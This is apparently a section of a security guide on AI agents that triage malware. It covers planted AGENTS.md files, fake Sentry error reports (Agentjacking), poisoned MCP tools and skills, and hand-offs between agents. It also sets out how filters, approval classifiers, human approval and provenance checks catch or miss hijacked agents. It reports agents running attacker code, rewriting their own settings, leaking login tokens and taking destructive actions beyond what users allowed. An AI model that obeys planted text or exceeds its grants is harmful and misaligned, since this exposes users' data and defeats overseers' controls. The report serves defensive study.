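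An unpacked file may also run without the usual warning. Operating systems ask for approval before running a program from the internet, but they typically recognise one by a mark that the browser or mail program attached. A file that an unpacker has just written may lack that mark. The unpacked file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, also differs from the packed file's, so a blocklist with only the packed file's hash won't stop it.

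VirusTotal's plug-in for OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, partly addresses this problem (VirusTotal, 2026). It watches the folders the agent uses, including Downloads and the temporary folder, and can quarantine files known to be malicious. A malware lab would have to exempt its own samples, which are the files most likely to trigger the quarantine.

A file attached to a case record reaches more people than one in a folder, because everyone who follows the case can open it. Many ticket and chat programs also turn web addresses into live links, and some fetch the page to show a preview. In the invoice case, that fetch could alert the attacker to the investigation. Analysts therefore usually write hostile addresses in a deliberately broken form, and a harness can do this automatically as part of a safe export process.

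### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

An extracted file can also be dangerous without being run. In October 2026, Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, reported stopping a customer's coding agent from installing the malicious npm package function-color. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains that the agent was following a text file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Nobody knew how the file had got there.

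Developers use AGENTS.md files, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, to give coding agents standing instructions for a project. Google Cloud points out that such files need no exploit code to influence which tools an agent uses and which files it trusts. A website can save one to the Downloads folder without a click, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site Bleeping Computer confirmed this with a harmless file.

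When Forever Security then tested the planted file, Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts, although most of these used a harmless substitute that only opened a calculator. Codex also changed its computer-wide settings, so every later session, in any project, ran the attacker's command.

Claude Code was harder to fool, and the researchers had to write a different file for it. In about half of their attempts, Claude Code changed a setting so that its requests went to a server they controlled. Those requests carried the user's login token, which let the researchers act as the user. In about a fifth of tests, they also got code to run in the same session through a helper agent that Claude Code had started.

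The agents in these cases were doing ordinary work rather than malware analysis, and the file probably came from a website. But an archive can contain a file called AGENTS.md, and an unpacker will write it to the output folder with everything else. An analyst might later start a coding agent in that folder to help with the case. Codex follows the file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. A permanent folder for extracted samples could become trusted in the same way, whereas a new folder for each sample would at least start out untrusted.

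VirusTotal's plug-in would probably miss a new file of this kind because, by default, it checks instruction files only by hash, and a hash can only match a file that someone has already submitted. This default is meant to keep private prompts from leaving the computer.

### Commands that people copy and packages that agents install

Even an analyst who is careful with suspicious attachments may paste a command from the agent's report into a terminal. For example, the invoice sample might contain text recommending a removal tool, which the agent repeats in its clean-up advice. If the analyst follows that advice, the command runs under the analyst's account, where the agent's restrictions don't apply. The harness can't block the command because the agent didn't make a tool call to run it.

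The analyst may also see something different from what the model read. Terminals treat certain characters, called control sequences, as instructions to do things like move the cursor or change a colour, instead of displaying them as text. Island's *Your AI can be given secret instructions in plain English* reports that 0.8% of MCP servers returned output with control sequences that could deceive a reader by hiding text, rewriting links or changing the clipboard. Island is a security vendor, and its figure covers tool servers, not malware samples. Still, a harness that sends a sample's logs to the terminal unfiltered would pass on any control sequences the malware's author had put in them.

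Agents also install software for their own use. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a study of 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The researchers examined the files these sites publish to help AI agents read them. On 120 of the sites, about 2%, the files pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that contacted them when installed. They received a connection from a Fortune 500 company's network in less than an hour, and from a few dozen more soon afterwards.

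The documentation in that study was wrong by accident, but a malware author could mislead an agent deliberately by creating a sample that resists the usual tools and naming a package in it. The analysis machine would need a connection to a package registry to install the package, and with that connection it may also be able to send data out.

Malware that reaches an ordinary workstation may find another agent there and use it. In August 2025, attackers published infected versions of Nx, a set of npm packages for software developers. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, which summarised an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, the malware looked for Claude Code and two similar agents on each victim's computer and used them to search for keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Thousands of secrets leaked from hundreds of organisations. The agents sometimes refused, and the attackers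 had to change their code to wait for slow ones. The victims were developers, but malware analysts may well have coding agents on their laptops too.

### Agentjacking

A ticket can carry an attack even without an attachment or link. On 9 June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published an attack it calls Agentjacking. It used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from other companies' software. Anyone can send Sentry a false report about a company's website, because the key for submitting reports is public by design. A developer's agent then retrieves the report through Sentry's MCP server. *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (Tenet Security, 2026) describes how agents including Claude Code and Cursor mistook text in the false report for Sentry's own advice on fixing the error, and installed a package that Tenet had chosen.

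Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose public keys would have accepted such reports, and saw more than 100 agents act on them. The two numbers don't give a success rate, because Tenet found the 2,388 by searching for keys, without attacking them. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* gives the second figure as more than 100 companies, but Tenet's own post gives it as agents. According to Forkast, the attack succeeded against Claude Code in 85% of Tenet's controlled tests. All these figures come from Tenet, a vendor. The package only tried to contact a research server, so the victims lost no data.

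The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the code even when told to ignore it. Sentry added a filter for the content Tenet had used but made no broader fix.

Malware triage differs from the situation Tenet studied in two ways. Tenet's agents were supposed to fix an error, so they had a reason to follow advice about fixing it, and the attacker could write directly to the system they read. The attacker who wrote the invoice script can't write to the company's case records, but the triage agent can, and any text it copies there from the sample will reach the next agent as part of the company's own records. Tenet's results are therefore better evidence about that next agent than about the triage agent.

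### Handover to an agent with wider rights

Companies often have good reasons to divide work between agents. One agent can examine the invoice script in a virtual machine, and another, with permission to change mail rules and isolate computers, can act on the findings. If the first agent passes on the attacker's text as its own recommendation, the second may have no way to tell that the text came from the attacker.

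SecurityWeek describes another attack by Tenet, on Seer, Sentry's AI agent for studying errors and proposing fixes. Seer read a crafted report and adopted the false fix in it as its own. A coding agent that trusted Seer then received the fix and ran the attacker's code. Both agents repair software and neither was examining malware, but a triage agent that recommends clean-up steps has the same relationship to the agent that carries them out.

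A handover between agents can make an attack more or less likely to succeed, depending on how much the second agent trusts the first. Suppose the second agent would obey text in a malware sample 5% of the time but follows the first agent's recommendations 60% of the time. If the first agent adopts the attacker's text in half of all cases, the attack succeeds 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6), six times as often as if the second agent had read the sample itself. The handover makes the attack less likely to succeed only if the first agent adopts the text in less than about 8% of cases (0.05 ÷ 0.6).

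Putting a cautious agent in front of a powerful one can work, but only if the second agent doesn't trust everything the first sends. Passing on a fixed set of values, such as a verdict and a list of addresses, gives the attacker fewer ways to influence the second agent than a paragraph of advice does. But the values can still be wrong. If the first agent reports the company's own mail server as hostile, the second may block it.

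Attackers can also use a second agent to develop the attack. Tenet had one AI session devise an attack on another and reports that the first session learned from each refusal what wording the target would accept, until the attack worked. This was a controlled lab test with memory turned off in both sessions. A malware author wouldn't normally see a defender's agent refuse, but could run the same process against a private copy of the agent.

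### Notes and settings that outlast the case

Deleting the virtual machine after each case removes the sample but not what the agent saved elsewhere. One danger is tainted-state promotion, in which the agent saves a guess and later treats it as fact. Santos-Grueiro tested only one cycle of saving and retrieving a note. The experiment did not cover how an agent's memory gradually drifts over many sessions, which a security team that keeps its records for years would also need to know.

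Changed settings are the better-documented danger, as with Codex in Forever Security's tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports Tenet's claim that attackers can also leave backdoors in an agent's configuration, memory and tools. If the harness loads its settings from a disk that is kept between cases, one hostile sample could affect the analysis of every later sample.

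### When the tool server or skill is malicious

The attack can also run from a tool to the agent. Someone may publish a malicious MCP server or skill, and the security team may install it before analyzing any samples. A skill is a folder of written instructions that teach an agent to do a particular kind of work. According to ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy*, Anthropic developed the format and published it as an open standard in late 2025.

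An MCP server can attack without running hostile code on the team's machines. The model uses the server's description of each tool to decide when to call it and which data to send. Putting hostile instructions in that description is known as tool poisoning. @IT recounts a scenario from Microsoft in which a finance agent uses an outside server to check suppliers' bank details. The server's owner quietly changes the tool's description, and the agent begins adding details of unpaid invoices to its requests, while the user sees only normal answers. In malware analysis, the extra data might come from another customer's case.

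Skills are harder to monitor than MCP servers. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports an argument from Noma Security, another vendor, that a defender can log what an agent sends to an MCP server and what comes back, but a skill goes straight into the model's context, where its effect depends on the rest of the conversation.

OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026. OX is also a vendor. Its percentages are easy to misread because Infosecurity Magazine gives some of them as shares of the components flagged as suspicious, without saying how many OX flagged.

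| What OX Security found | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | Flagged MCP servers |
| Code that runs during installation or import | 16% | Flagged MCP servers |
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 26% | Skills, probably the flagged ones |
| Code that runs during installation or import | 0% | Skills, probably the flagged ones |
| Instructions to send data out | 44% | Skills, probably the flagged ones |
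| A source owner that OX could identify | 70% | MCP servers, possibly only the flagged ones |
| Hosting on the publisher's own systems | 67% | MCP servers, possibly only the flagged ones |
| Malicious in the first version OX saw | 82% | Probably the malicious MCP servers |

The first row therefore doesn't mean that 22% of all MCP servers contain prompt injection. The figures suggest that a scanner looking only for hostile code would miss many of the flagged skills, since none of them ran code during installation.

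Snyk, also a vendor, scanned about 4,000 skills and found at least one critical problem in 534 of them (13.4%) and some security flaw in 1,467 (36.8%). These counts include honest mistakes such as exposed passwords, so the share of skills written to do harm must be lower. *Technical Report* (2026), which sorts the threats from skills into eight categories, scanned skills using both fixed rules and language models as judges, but an attacker can try to mislead the models through the skill's text.

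Neither set of figures includes a separate count for malware analysis tools. But a malicious decompiler server would be especially damaging, because it could return false code for a real sample. An agent relying on it would have no reliable code to check its conclusions against. If the publisher also hosts the server, every file the agent submits to it leaves the company.

OX suggests asking who controls a tool, whether the code it runs matches what the publisher claims, and whether the team would notice a change. A team that runs GhidraMCP on its own machines can compare the installed code with the public source and decide when to update. It can do neither with a server on someone else's computer, where the publisher can change the code between samples.

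## Can filters, approval classifiers or people catch a hijacked agent?

An agent is hijacked when content from a sample makes it or one of its tools act for the attacker. Security teams commonly rely on four safeguards to catch this: a filter on what the tools print, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, a classifier that approves commands, and a person who approves them. All four work only if some text or command looks wrong, so none of them can stop a malformed file from taking over an unpacker.

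### Filters on tool output

A filter checks a tool's output before the harness adds it to the model's prompt. It has to check every result, not just the original file, because packing hides text as well as code. In the invoice case, a filter on the email attachment would probably have found nothing, because the lines addressed to an AI analyst were in a packed program inside an encoded block.

The simplest filters search for fixed patterns. Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, tested one on 20 small programs with the same kind of planted text as the four in their earlier experiment. The filter looked for the markers that chat software uses to show whose turn it is, which ordinary C programs seldom contain. After the researchers slightly changed the markers' format, the filter caught none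 of the 20 programs.

The change also weakened the attack. The number of programs for which Qwen3-8B gave the false description fell from all 20 to eight, and for GPT-OSS-120B it fell from 13 to 10. GPT-OSS-120B's original 13 is a better guide to how well such text works on another model than the four out of four in the earlier experiment.

The researchers also built a neural classifier. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, turns a tool's output into 2,048 numbers, and a network trained on labelled examples turns those into

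P(malicious | x)

which is the probability that the output x contains an attack. This classifier found all 20 attacks in listings of the programs' strings, with either format. It did worse on decompiled code, where it flagged only 15 of the 24 functions that contained planted text.

The next test used an adaptive attack, which adjusts to the defence. The search program could use the classifier's score while it looked for text that would both pass the filter and fool the model. It found such text for 13 of the 20 programs when the filter read decompiled code, and for all 20 when the filter read only string listings. A filter should therefore check exactly what the model is about to read, since checking one tool's output gives little information about another's.

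A security team can't predict its false alarm rate from this experiment. The classifier's published scores are consistent with a test set of about 41 texts, with one false alarm among 36 harmless ones, and that sample is far too small to estimate a rate. The harmless programs were also basic C examples from public collections. Commercial software is more varied, and some of it now contains language-model prompts unrelated to any attack.

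Widely used filters have the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, including four stand-alone detectors of hostile text. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The attack program received each detector's confidence score, which a company wouldn't show to a malware author. But only one of the four detectors is proprietary, so an attacker could probably run the others themselves.

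Much of the text that successfully hijacked agents looked like a routine note about company procedure. A detector strict enough to flag it would also flag a lot of harmless text, and combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which include much of what malware authors have planted so far.

Misleading content that contains no instruction, such as Gaslight's false error messages or the documentation in Friendly Fire, is harder still to filter.

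A team also has to decide what the harness does with text that the filter flags. Crawford and McClure propose withholding it from the model. This protects the model but removes evidence, and an attacker might put suspicious text in the one function that steals passwords so that the filter hides it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's filter instead passes the text on with a warning, so the model still has to handle it correctly. For malware, a reasonable compromise is to withhold the text, record the flag as a finding about the sample, and issue no "harmless" verdict until something else has examined the withheld part.

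### Models trained to resist injection

Developers train models to keep to the user's task when the material they read contains instructions. Unlike a filter, the model has the analyst's request and can judge whether a piece of text should change the task. This training also helps against planted instructions to give a false verdict, which no check on commands would catch.

Published success rates for prompt injection have fallen quickly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes July results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. Over 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based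 prompt injection* reports that, in a separate test of agents that control a web browser, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. It also reports that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Cheaper models are catching up too, which matters to a team with thousands of files to process. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports such progress for Claude Haiku 5.5.

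These rates depend heavily on the setting and on how often the attacker can try. VentureBeat compared two sets of February results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. In a graphical interface, with extended reasoning turned on and no added safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Malware authors can practise in private, so the rate over many attempts is more relevant to them.

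A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks may also be very weak evidence that a model is secure. Meta SecAlign, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, is a model trained specifically to resist injection. Attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time in a standard test with fixed attacks and 96% of the time with adaptive attacks. SecAlign was a research model from 2025, so the result doesn't show that Opus 5 would fail in the same way.

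How each test produced its attacks matters when interpreting the results. In the Trajectory Labs test, every attack on Claude in auto mode failed. According to Anthropic, those attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, rather than the models tested. Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

None of these tests covered verdicts on hostile files, where an attacker succeeds by getting one word changed in the report. Training a model to resist planted instructions also does not train it to treat a plausible function name as possibly misleading.

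### Classifiers that approve commands

The best-documented approval classifier is the one in Claude Code's auto mode. Commands that only read files skip the check, and so do edits to files inside the project folder. For everything else, a fast first stage gives a yes or no without reasoning, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first would block.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output or the agent's explanations. Anthropic leaves these out to keep hostile text from reaching the classifier and to keep the agent's explanations from leading it to a bad decision. As a result, the classifier often can't determine where a value came from. If the invoice agent tries to fetch a web address that came from the password stealer, the classifier can detect only that the analyst never mentioned the address. Some of the attacker's text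 may also reach the classifier inside the tool calls, because the agent writes their arguments after reading the sample.

The first three rows below show error rates from Anthropic's March 2026 post, which drew on three sets of data. The last two rows come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports the first independent test. It used 128 requests that were deliberately vague about which files, jobs or services the agent could touch.

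| What the test covered | Dangerous actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent went too far | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured |
| 253 actions after vague requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 of those 253 that the classifier checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |

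The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, it might treat a request to tidy up some work as permission to delete it.

Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because they chose requests where permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse. They tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the version of auto mode available that spring, and didn't include prompt injection. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial cases. The changes cut its miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%.

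The most useful finding for malware analysis is that the classifier never checks edits to files in the project folder. Auto mode allows these edits automatically because developers can review and undo them, and they made up more than a third of the actions. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file instead. If a security team keeps its case notes in the agent's working folder, auto mode won't check what the agent writes there.

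A classifier also can't tell what a compiled program will do from the command that starts it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed the command the user had asked for. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of what changed, which adds about half a second to each allowed command. This should work well for careless programs, but malware that detects the sandbox could still get a clean report.

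### Human approval

A person can understand context that a classifier lacks, but an approval prompt usually shows only a command and two buttons. Anthropic reported in a March post that users accept 93% of these prompts, and its August figure is 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably fine.

An experiment that Anthropic published in August gives better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

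Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default when it published these results, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and people protecting their own files might be more careful. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with people ceasing to read prompts that are nearly always harmless.

Having a person check whatever the classifier allows would probably add little, judging by the same data. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had rejected only six of those. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A person who saw fewer prompts might read them more carefully, but the experiment didn't test that.

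Approving commands out of habit is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's conclusion and to overlook or explain away evidence against it. The bias tends to be stronger when the system is usually right. Suppose the agent has given an analyst several hundred correct verdicts, and then calls the invoice script a harmless accounting tool. The report is well written and quotes real function names from the program. The analyst could open Ghidra and check, but has had no reason to for weeks, and forty more reports are waiting. The experiment with the paid testers measured whether people approved commands, not whether they trusted verdicts, so it is only indirect evidence of how often analysts would accept a wrong verdict.

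The approval prompt can also be misleading. Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported in July 2026 that a weakness affected six AI coding assistants, and that in several of them the approval screen did not show which file the agent would actually change.

People do object when a question is worth their attention. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. The comparison isn't quite fair, because plans give people more to disagree with, but it still suggests that a malware team should ask its analysts to approve only a few important steps, such as releasing a held email, and show them the decompiled function or other raw evidence alongside the agent's conclusion. An analyst who has to approve each of 30 tool calls in an eight-minute session will learn to approve them without checking.

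### Twenty thousand samples a day

A filter that sounds accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. In an example with invented numbers, a company examines 20,000 samples a day, and 20 of them contain text meant to mislead an AI agent. The company has a good filter, which catches 95% of such text and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

On an average day, it catches 19 of the 20 and misses one. It also flags 1% of the other 19,980 samples, which is about 200 false alarms. The share of flagged samples that really contain an attack is

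(p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of samples with injected text (0.001), r is the share of those that the filter catches (0.95), and f is the false-alarm rate (0.01). The result is about 0.087, so fewer than one flag in 11 is genuine. If an analyst spent five minutes on each of the 219 flagged samples, the work would take about 18 hours a day. Analysts who find nothing in ten flags out of eleven will also start to dismiss them, for the same reason that Claude Code users stop reading prompts.

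Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce false alarms to about 20 a day, and roughly half the flags would then be genuine. But a less sensitive filter usually misses more attacks.

The single miss is also not random, because the 95% applies to attacks that somebody has already collected, while an attacker who can test against the filter will send whatever gets through. Suppose the filter missed 13 of the 20 daily attacks, the same proportion for which Crawford and McClure's search found a way past their classifier. The company would still have its 200 false alarms, and the dashboard would hardly change, with daily flags falling only from 219 to 207.

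A filter can still be worth running if no one has to read every flag. The harness could automatically send flagged samples to a second analysis by conventional tools, or to an agent that can't write to the case records. A false alarm would then take some computing time instead of five minutes of an analyst's time. Malware campaigns tend to reuse their text, so grouping identical flags would leave far fewer than 219 for a person to review, and a sudden cluster could be the first sign of a new campaign such as Hades.

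The more dangerous mistake is to assume that an unflagged sample is safe and give the agent more freedom with it. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation for managed agents, a model's behaviour is not a security control. The same applies to a filter that is a model. Of the 19,781 samples that pass the filter on an ordinary day, one contains an attack, and nobody knows which, so all of them need the same fixed limits on what the agent can do.

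## How can tool requests and findings be checked outside the model?

A sample has to influence the agent that analyzes it. If the invoice program is packed, the agent should unpack it, and if one function refers to a web address, the agent should probably read that function first. Santos-Grueiro based a set of controls, RARE-Guard, on the rule that content from a sample may guide the analysis but may not authorize an action. The harness can apply this rule without determining whether the sample has misled the model, because it checks the model's tool requests and findings against records that the model can't alter.

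Under this rule, having access isn't enough. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a similar point about company systems, where a valid credential may let an agent in without showing which actions anyone has authorized.

### Forms instead of commands

Least privilege is the security principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. For an analysis agent, it applies first to the list of tools. An agent that sorts incoming files needs to read decompiled code but doesn't need to rename functions, so the team can leave out GhidraMCP's renaming tools. The principle also applies to each request, because a permitted tool can still do harm if it is called with the wrong arguments.

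Tool authorization is the check on each request. The model fills in a form instead of writing a command. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the form names a tool, gives its arguments, states a purpose and cites the records that prompted the request. A record is a piece of earlier tool output to which the harness has given an identifier, or handle, such as "record 204". Fixed rules then check the form:

1. The tool must be on the list for this task. A raw shell is never on the list.
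2. Each argument must have the right type and stay within set bounds. The model gives a sample number, not a file path, and picks options from a short menu. It can't choose a program to run or a network address to contact.
3. The analyst must have granted this operation. The grant comes from the analyst's own instructions, and nothing in the sample can create or widen it.
4. The request must fit within limits on resources such as time, memory and the amount of output.

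The tool runs only if the request passes every check. The request's stated purpose does not affect the decision, because the model wrote it after reading the sample, but it helps an analyst reading the log later. The harness logs the proposal, the decision and the execution separately, so the analyst can distinguish a dangerous model request from a dangerous tool action.

### A policy for the unpacker

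A policy for the unpacker in the invoice case could be this short. The limits are invented.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tool | "Unpack", which reads the file and never runs it |
| Sample | The number of a file in the open case |
| Format | UPX, ASPack or "detect automatically" |
| Grant | The analyst has allowed static analysis in this case |
| Limits | 60 seconds, 1 GB of memory, 200 MB of output, ten calls per case |
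| Result | A new numbered sample in the same case |
| Anything else | Refuse and log |

Suppose the agent asks to unpack sample 17 as UPX and cites record 204, which contains the identification tool's UPX result. Sample 17 belongs to the case, UPX is one of the available options, the analyst has allowed static analysis, and this is the third of ten permitted calls. The harness therefore runs the unpacker and saves the result as sample 18.

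Text inside sample 18 then mentions an older file by its number, 3105, and the agent asks to unpack that file for comparison. The request is correctly formed, but the harness refuses it because sample 3105 belongs to another customer's case. It would refuse whether the text tricked the model or the model was just being thorough. The request cites the record that prompted it, so the analyst can find the text.

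A policy like this can't stop the agent from skipping a necessary step. If the sample leads the model not to decompile the function that sends the passwords, the harness has no request to refuse. The team can partly fix this by having the harness reject any "harmless" verdict until certain steps are complete. If sample 17 exploits a bug in the unpacker during an allowed call, only the sandbox can limit the damage.

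Good policies also get harder to write as the number of tools grows. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on office and shopping tasks that offered an agent about 33 tools on average. One of them, Progent, controls which tools an agent may use and updates its policies as the agent works. It lost much of its usefulness on these tasks, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of setting accurate policies for so many tools. REMnux has more than 200 tools, so a team would do better to write careful policies for a dozen of them than loose ones for all.

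### Testing the rules on paired programs

Santos-Grueiro tested his controls in July 2026. The RARE in their name stands for Representation-Confusion Attacks in Reverse Engineering, his term for attacks that cause the invalid promotions described earlier. He wrote small, harmless C programs, such as configuration readers and decoding routines, and compiled several versions of each. The clean version is the original. The adversarial version changes a string, function name, log entry or similar detail and is meant to cause one particular mistake. A control version adds similar content that isn't meant to mislead, to check whether models get worse simply because there is more to read.

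He then ran the versions on fixed inputs and confirmed that they gave the same results. A model therefore has no good reason to reach different conclusions about them, although the test doesn't prove that they behave identically on every input.

Each adversarial version has a target, which is the unsafe action or false claim that its author wants from the model. The effect of the attack is

P(target | adversarial) − P(target | clean)

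or the share of adversarial cases in which the model produces the target, minus the share of clean cases in which it does. The subtraction is necessary because models also make false claims about programs that contain no attack. A model that quotes the planted text or rejects it hasn't produced the target.

The first experiment was a broad survey of 30 programs, four models and four ways of presenting tool output, with 11,520 model calls. The effect was +3.9 percentage points with no protection and −3.9 with the most protective presentation, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. In the 374 cases that could be scored under both presentations, the two differed by 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 15.6). But the protective presentation changed several things at once, so the survey can't show which of them helped. Santos-Grueiro also defined the targets after collecting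 the responses, and he treats these results as exploratory.

The survey found a safeguard that failed because it did not check the false claims. The protective presentation included an automatic validator, outside the model, that checked the model's answer, but all 28 answers that contained a target were still wrong afterwards. In 25 of them, the validator had checked something other than the false claim, and in the other three it had skipped the relevant field.

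The second experiment is much better evidence. It used 20 new programs and two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and Santos-Grueiro fixed the targets and rules in advance. When the harness mixed text from the sample into the prompt without marking it, the models proposed the planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 adversarial cases and in none of the 40 clean ones. When the harness presented the text strictly as data, the models still made 15 unsafe proposals. Tool authorization denied all 15 and allowed all 40 matching requests from the analyst.

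The design nearly guarantees the 15 denials, because persuasive text can't change a fixed rule. The 40 allowed requests are more informative, since a harness that refused everything would also deny every attack. However, the models completed the task in only eight of those 40 cases, so correct authorization didn't ensure a successful analysis.

The third experiment used output from Ghidra, angr and radare2 on 16 more programs. The planted text reached the same two models in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action. The rules therefore had no unsafe requests to deny, and the only evidence of how they handle such requests is still the 15 in the second experiment.

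### Three tools and one string

The agent's findings also need checking. Suppose the invoice program contains a string that names a keylogger, and runs a function that does nothing with the string except print it. Ghidra, radare2 and angr each report the string and the function that uses it. The model concludes that the program records keystrokes and cites all three reports.

If the harness accepts a claim with at least two supporting records, three records are enough and it accepts this one. But all three describe the same string at the same place in the same file. If the harness counts places instead of records, the claim has one piece of support, which is below the threshold, and the harness marks it as insufficiently supported. (The threshold of two is only for illustration.)

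To count this way, the harness needs each record's provenance, meaning where that piece of tool output came from and how it was derived. Santos-Grueiro's harness keeps this in a table that the model can't see or edit. The model cites a handle such as "record 204", and the harness looks up the location in the file or the moment in the program's run that produced the record. If the model invents a handle, the lookup fails and the citation doesn't support the claim. The table has to exist from the start, because once a pipeline has merged tool output into ordinary text, nobody can reliably reconstruct which parts came from where.

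Grouping by location misses some repetitions. For example, an unpacker might decode one block of data into both a string and a settings file, which are in different places. A second rule therefore traces each record back through the steps that produced it and groups records that have a common source.

Santos-Grueiro compared two checks on the same draft reports. The Support Gate requires a suitable type of evidence for each claim and, where it matters, requires that evidence to come from code the program can reach. It then counts the records. The Provenance Gate applies the same requirements but groups the records by origin before counting.

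| Drafts tested | Number | False claims accepted by Support Gate | False claims accepted by Provenance Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, one origin shown several times | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| Third experiment, three tools combined | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Third experiment, one tool at a time | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Third experiment, clean programs | 32 | 6 | 6 |
| Third experiment, control programs | 32 | 4 | 4 |

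Both checks also accepted every properly supported claim in the matching tests, 40 in the second experiment and 32 in the third. The grouping accounts for the difference between the two checks, since they agreed in all 384 comparisons when Santos-Grueiro deleted the links between records and rechecked the second experiment's drafts.

In the third experiment, 16 of the 32 false claims rested on a single location, and grouping by location was enough to reject them. The other 16 came from different locations with a common ancestor, and the harness accepted them all until it used the second rule.

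In 47 of the 48 single-tool drafts, the model cited no usable evidence for the false claim, so the zeros for single tools don't show that using one tool is safer. Single tools also supported fewer true claims. Both checks accepted all 16 with Ghidra alone, but only nine with radare2 and five with angr. Combining tools is worthwhile as long as the harness can detect when they are repeating each other.

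Grouping can't fix the errors in the clean and control rows, because the model made those false claims without a planted repetition. In the second experiment, the overall share of responses that were both correct and safe rose only from 40.6% to 47.8% with the Provenance Gate, so more than half were still incorrect, unsafe or both.

After the third experiment, Santos-Grueiro found another problem. The harness had correctly rejected the 32 false claims, but the model repeated the false claim every time in the report's free-text field. He fixed this by having ordinary software write the final report from the checked claims alone. In the invoice case, an analyst would read "keylogging: insufficient evidence" without also seeing a paragraph from the model that says the opposite.

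### What the experiments leave untested

None of the programs was malware or was written to defeat these rules. The tests that isolated the rules used two models, and the tool sessions lasted two turns with a fixed list of operations. A real agent may make dozens of calls and carry a mistake from one to the next.

An attacker who knew about the grouping could put the same false information in two unrelated parts of the program, and the harness would count the two copies separately because it had no recorded link between them. Santos-Grueiro cautions that separate origins in his table don't prove independence. In one sense nothing in the file is independent, since the malware's author controls all of it, but a harness that grouped everything by author could never accept a claim based on the file alone.

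For a serious finding, it is therefore better to require a different kind of evidence than more of the same kind. A log of the password stealer opening the browser's password file is stronger evidence than any number of strings. Rules about the type of evidence aren't enough, because the false claims that the Support Gate accepted had already passed those rules. A harness can also check that a function is reachable much more easily than it can check that the model's description of the function is correct.

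### Planning without seeing the sample

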